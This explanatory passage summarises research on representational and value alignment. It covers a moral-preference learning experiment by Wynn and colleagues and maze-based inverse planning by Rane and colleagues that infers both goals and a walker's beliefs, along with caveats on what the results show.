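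They tested the idea with short descriptions of 50 actions. At each of 1,000 steps, an agent chose one of ten randomly selected actions and received a noisy reward based on people's moral ratings of it. The agent's similarity judgements came from a language model and stayed fixed, so the agent could learn only which actions people valued. Agents with more human-like similarity judgements learned faster, chose fewer actions that people rated as bad and generalised better to new actions. The pattern held for ten kinds of value, including honesty and fairness.

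The experiment is small, and its agents chose from a list instead of acting in the world. Another possible confound is that people may judge theft and assault to be similar partly because both are wrong. Human-like similarities would then already contain some of the moral judgements the agent had to learn. Wynn and colleagues describe representational alignment as helpful but not sufficient for value alignment.

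Rane and colleagues make the stronger claim that people and AI systems must align their concepts before they can even attempt to align values. In earlier work on inferring values from behaviour, they illustrate the problem with Alice, who wants coffee. She prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building. She doesn't realise the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows about the route will conclude that she prefers the restaurant.

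The researchers simulated such cases in simple mazes. A standard algorithm inferred only what the walker wanted, while a second algorithm also inferred how the walker understood the maze:

P(R, T̃ | path) ∝ P(path | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

R is what the walker values, and T̃ is which moves the walker thinks are possible. In one case, the walker reached the preferred goal in only one of three mazes because the other two required shortcuts the walker hadn't noticed. The standard algorithm inferred the wrong goal with high confidence, while the second algorithm inferred the right one. When 100 people watched the same paths, their inferences were much closer to the second algorithm's.

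This supports a weaker claim than the one about shared concepts. The successful algorithm had information about the shortcuts that the walker lacked, and it succeeded by inferring how the walker's understanding of the maze differed from its own. Training a model to group objects as people do may make such inferences easier, but the model also needs to recognise when a particular person sees the situation differently.
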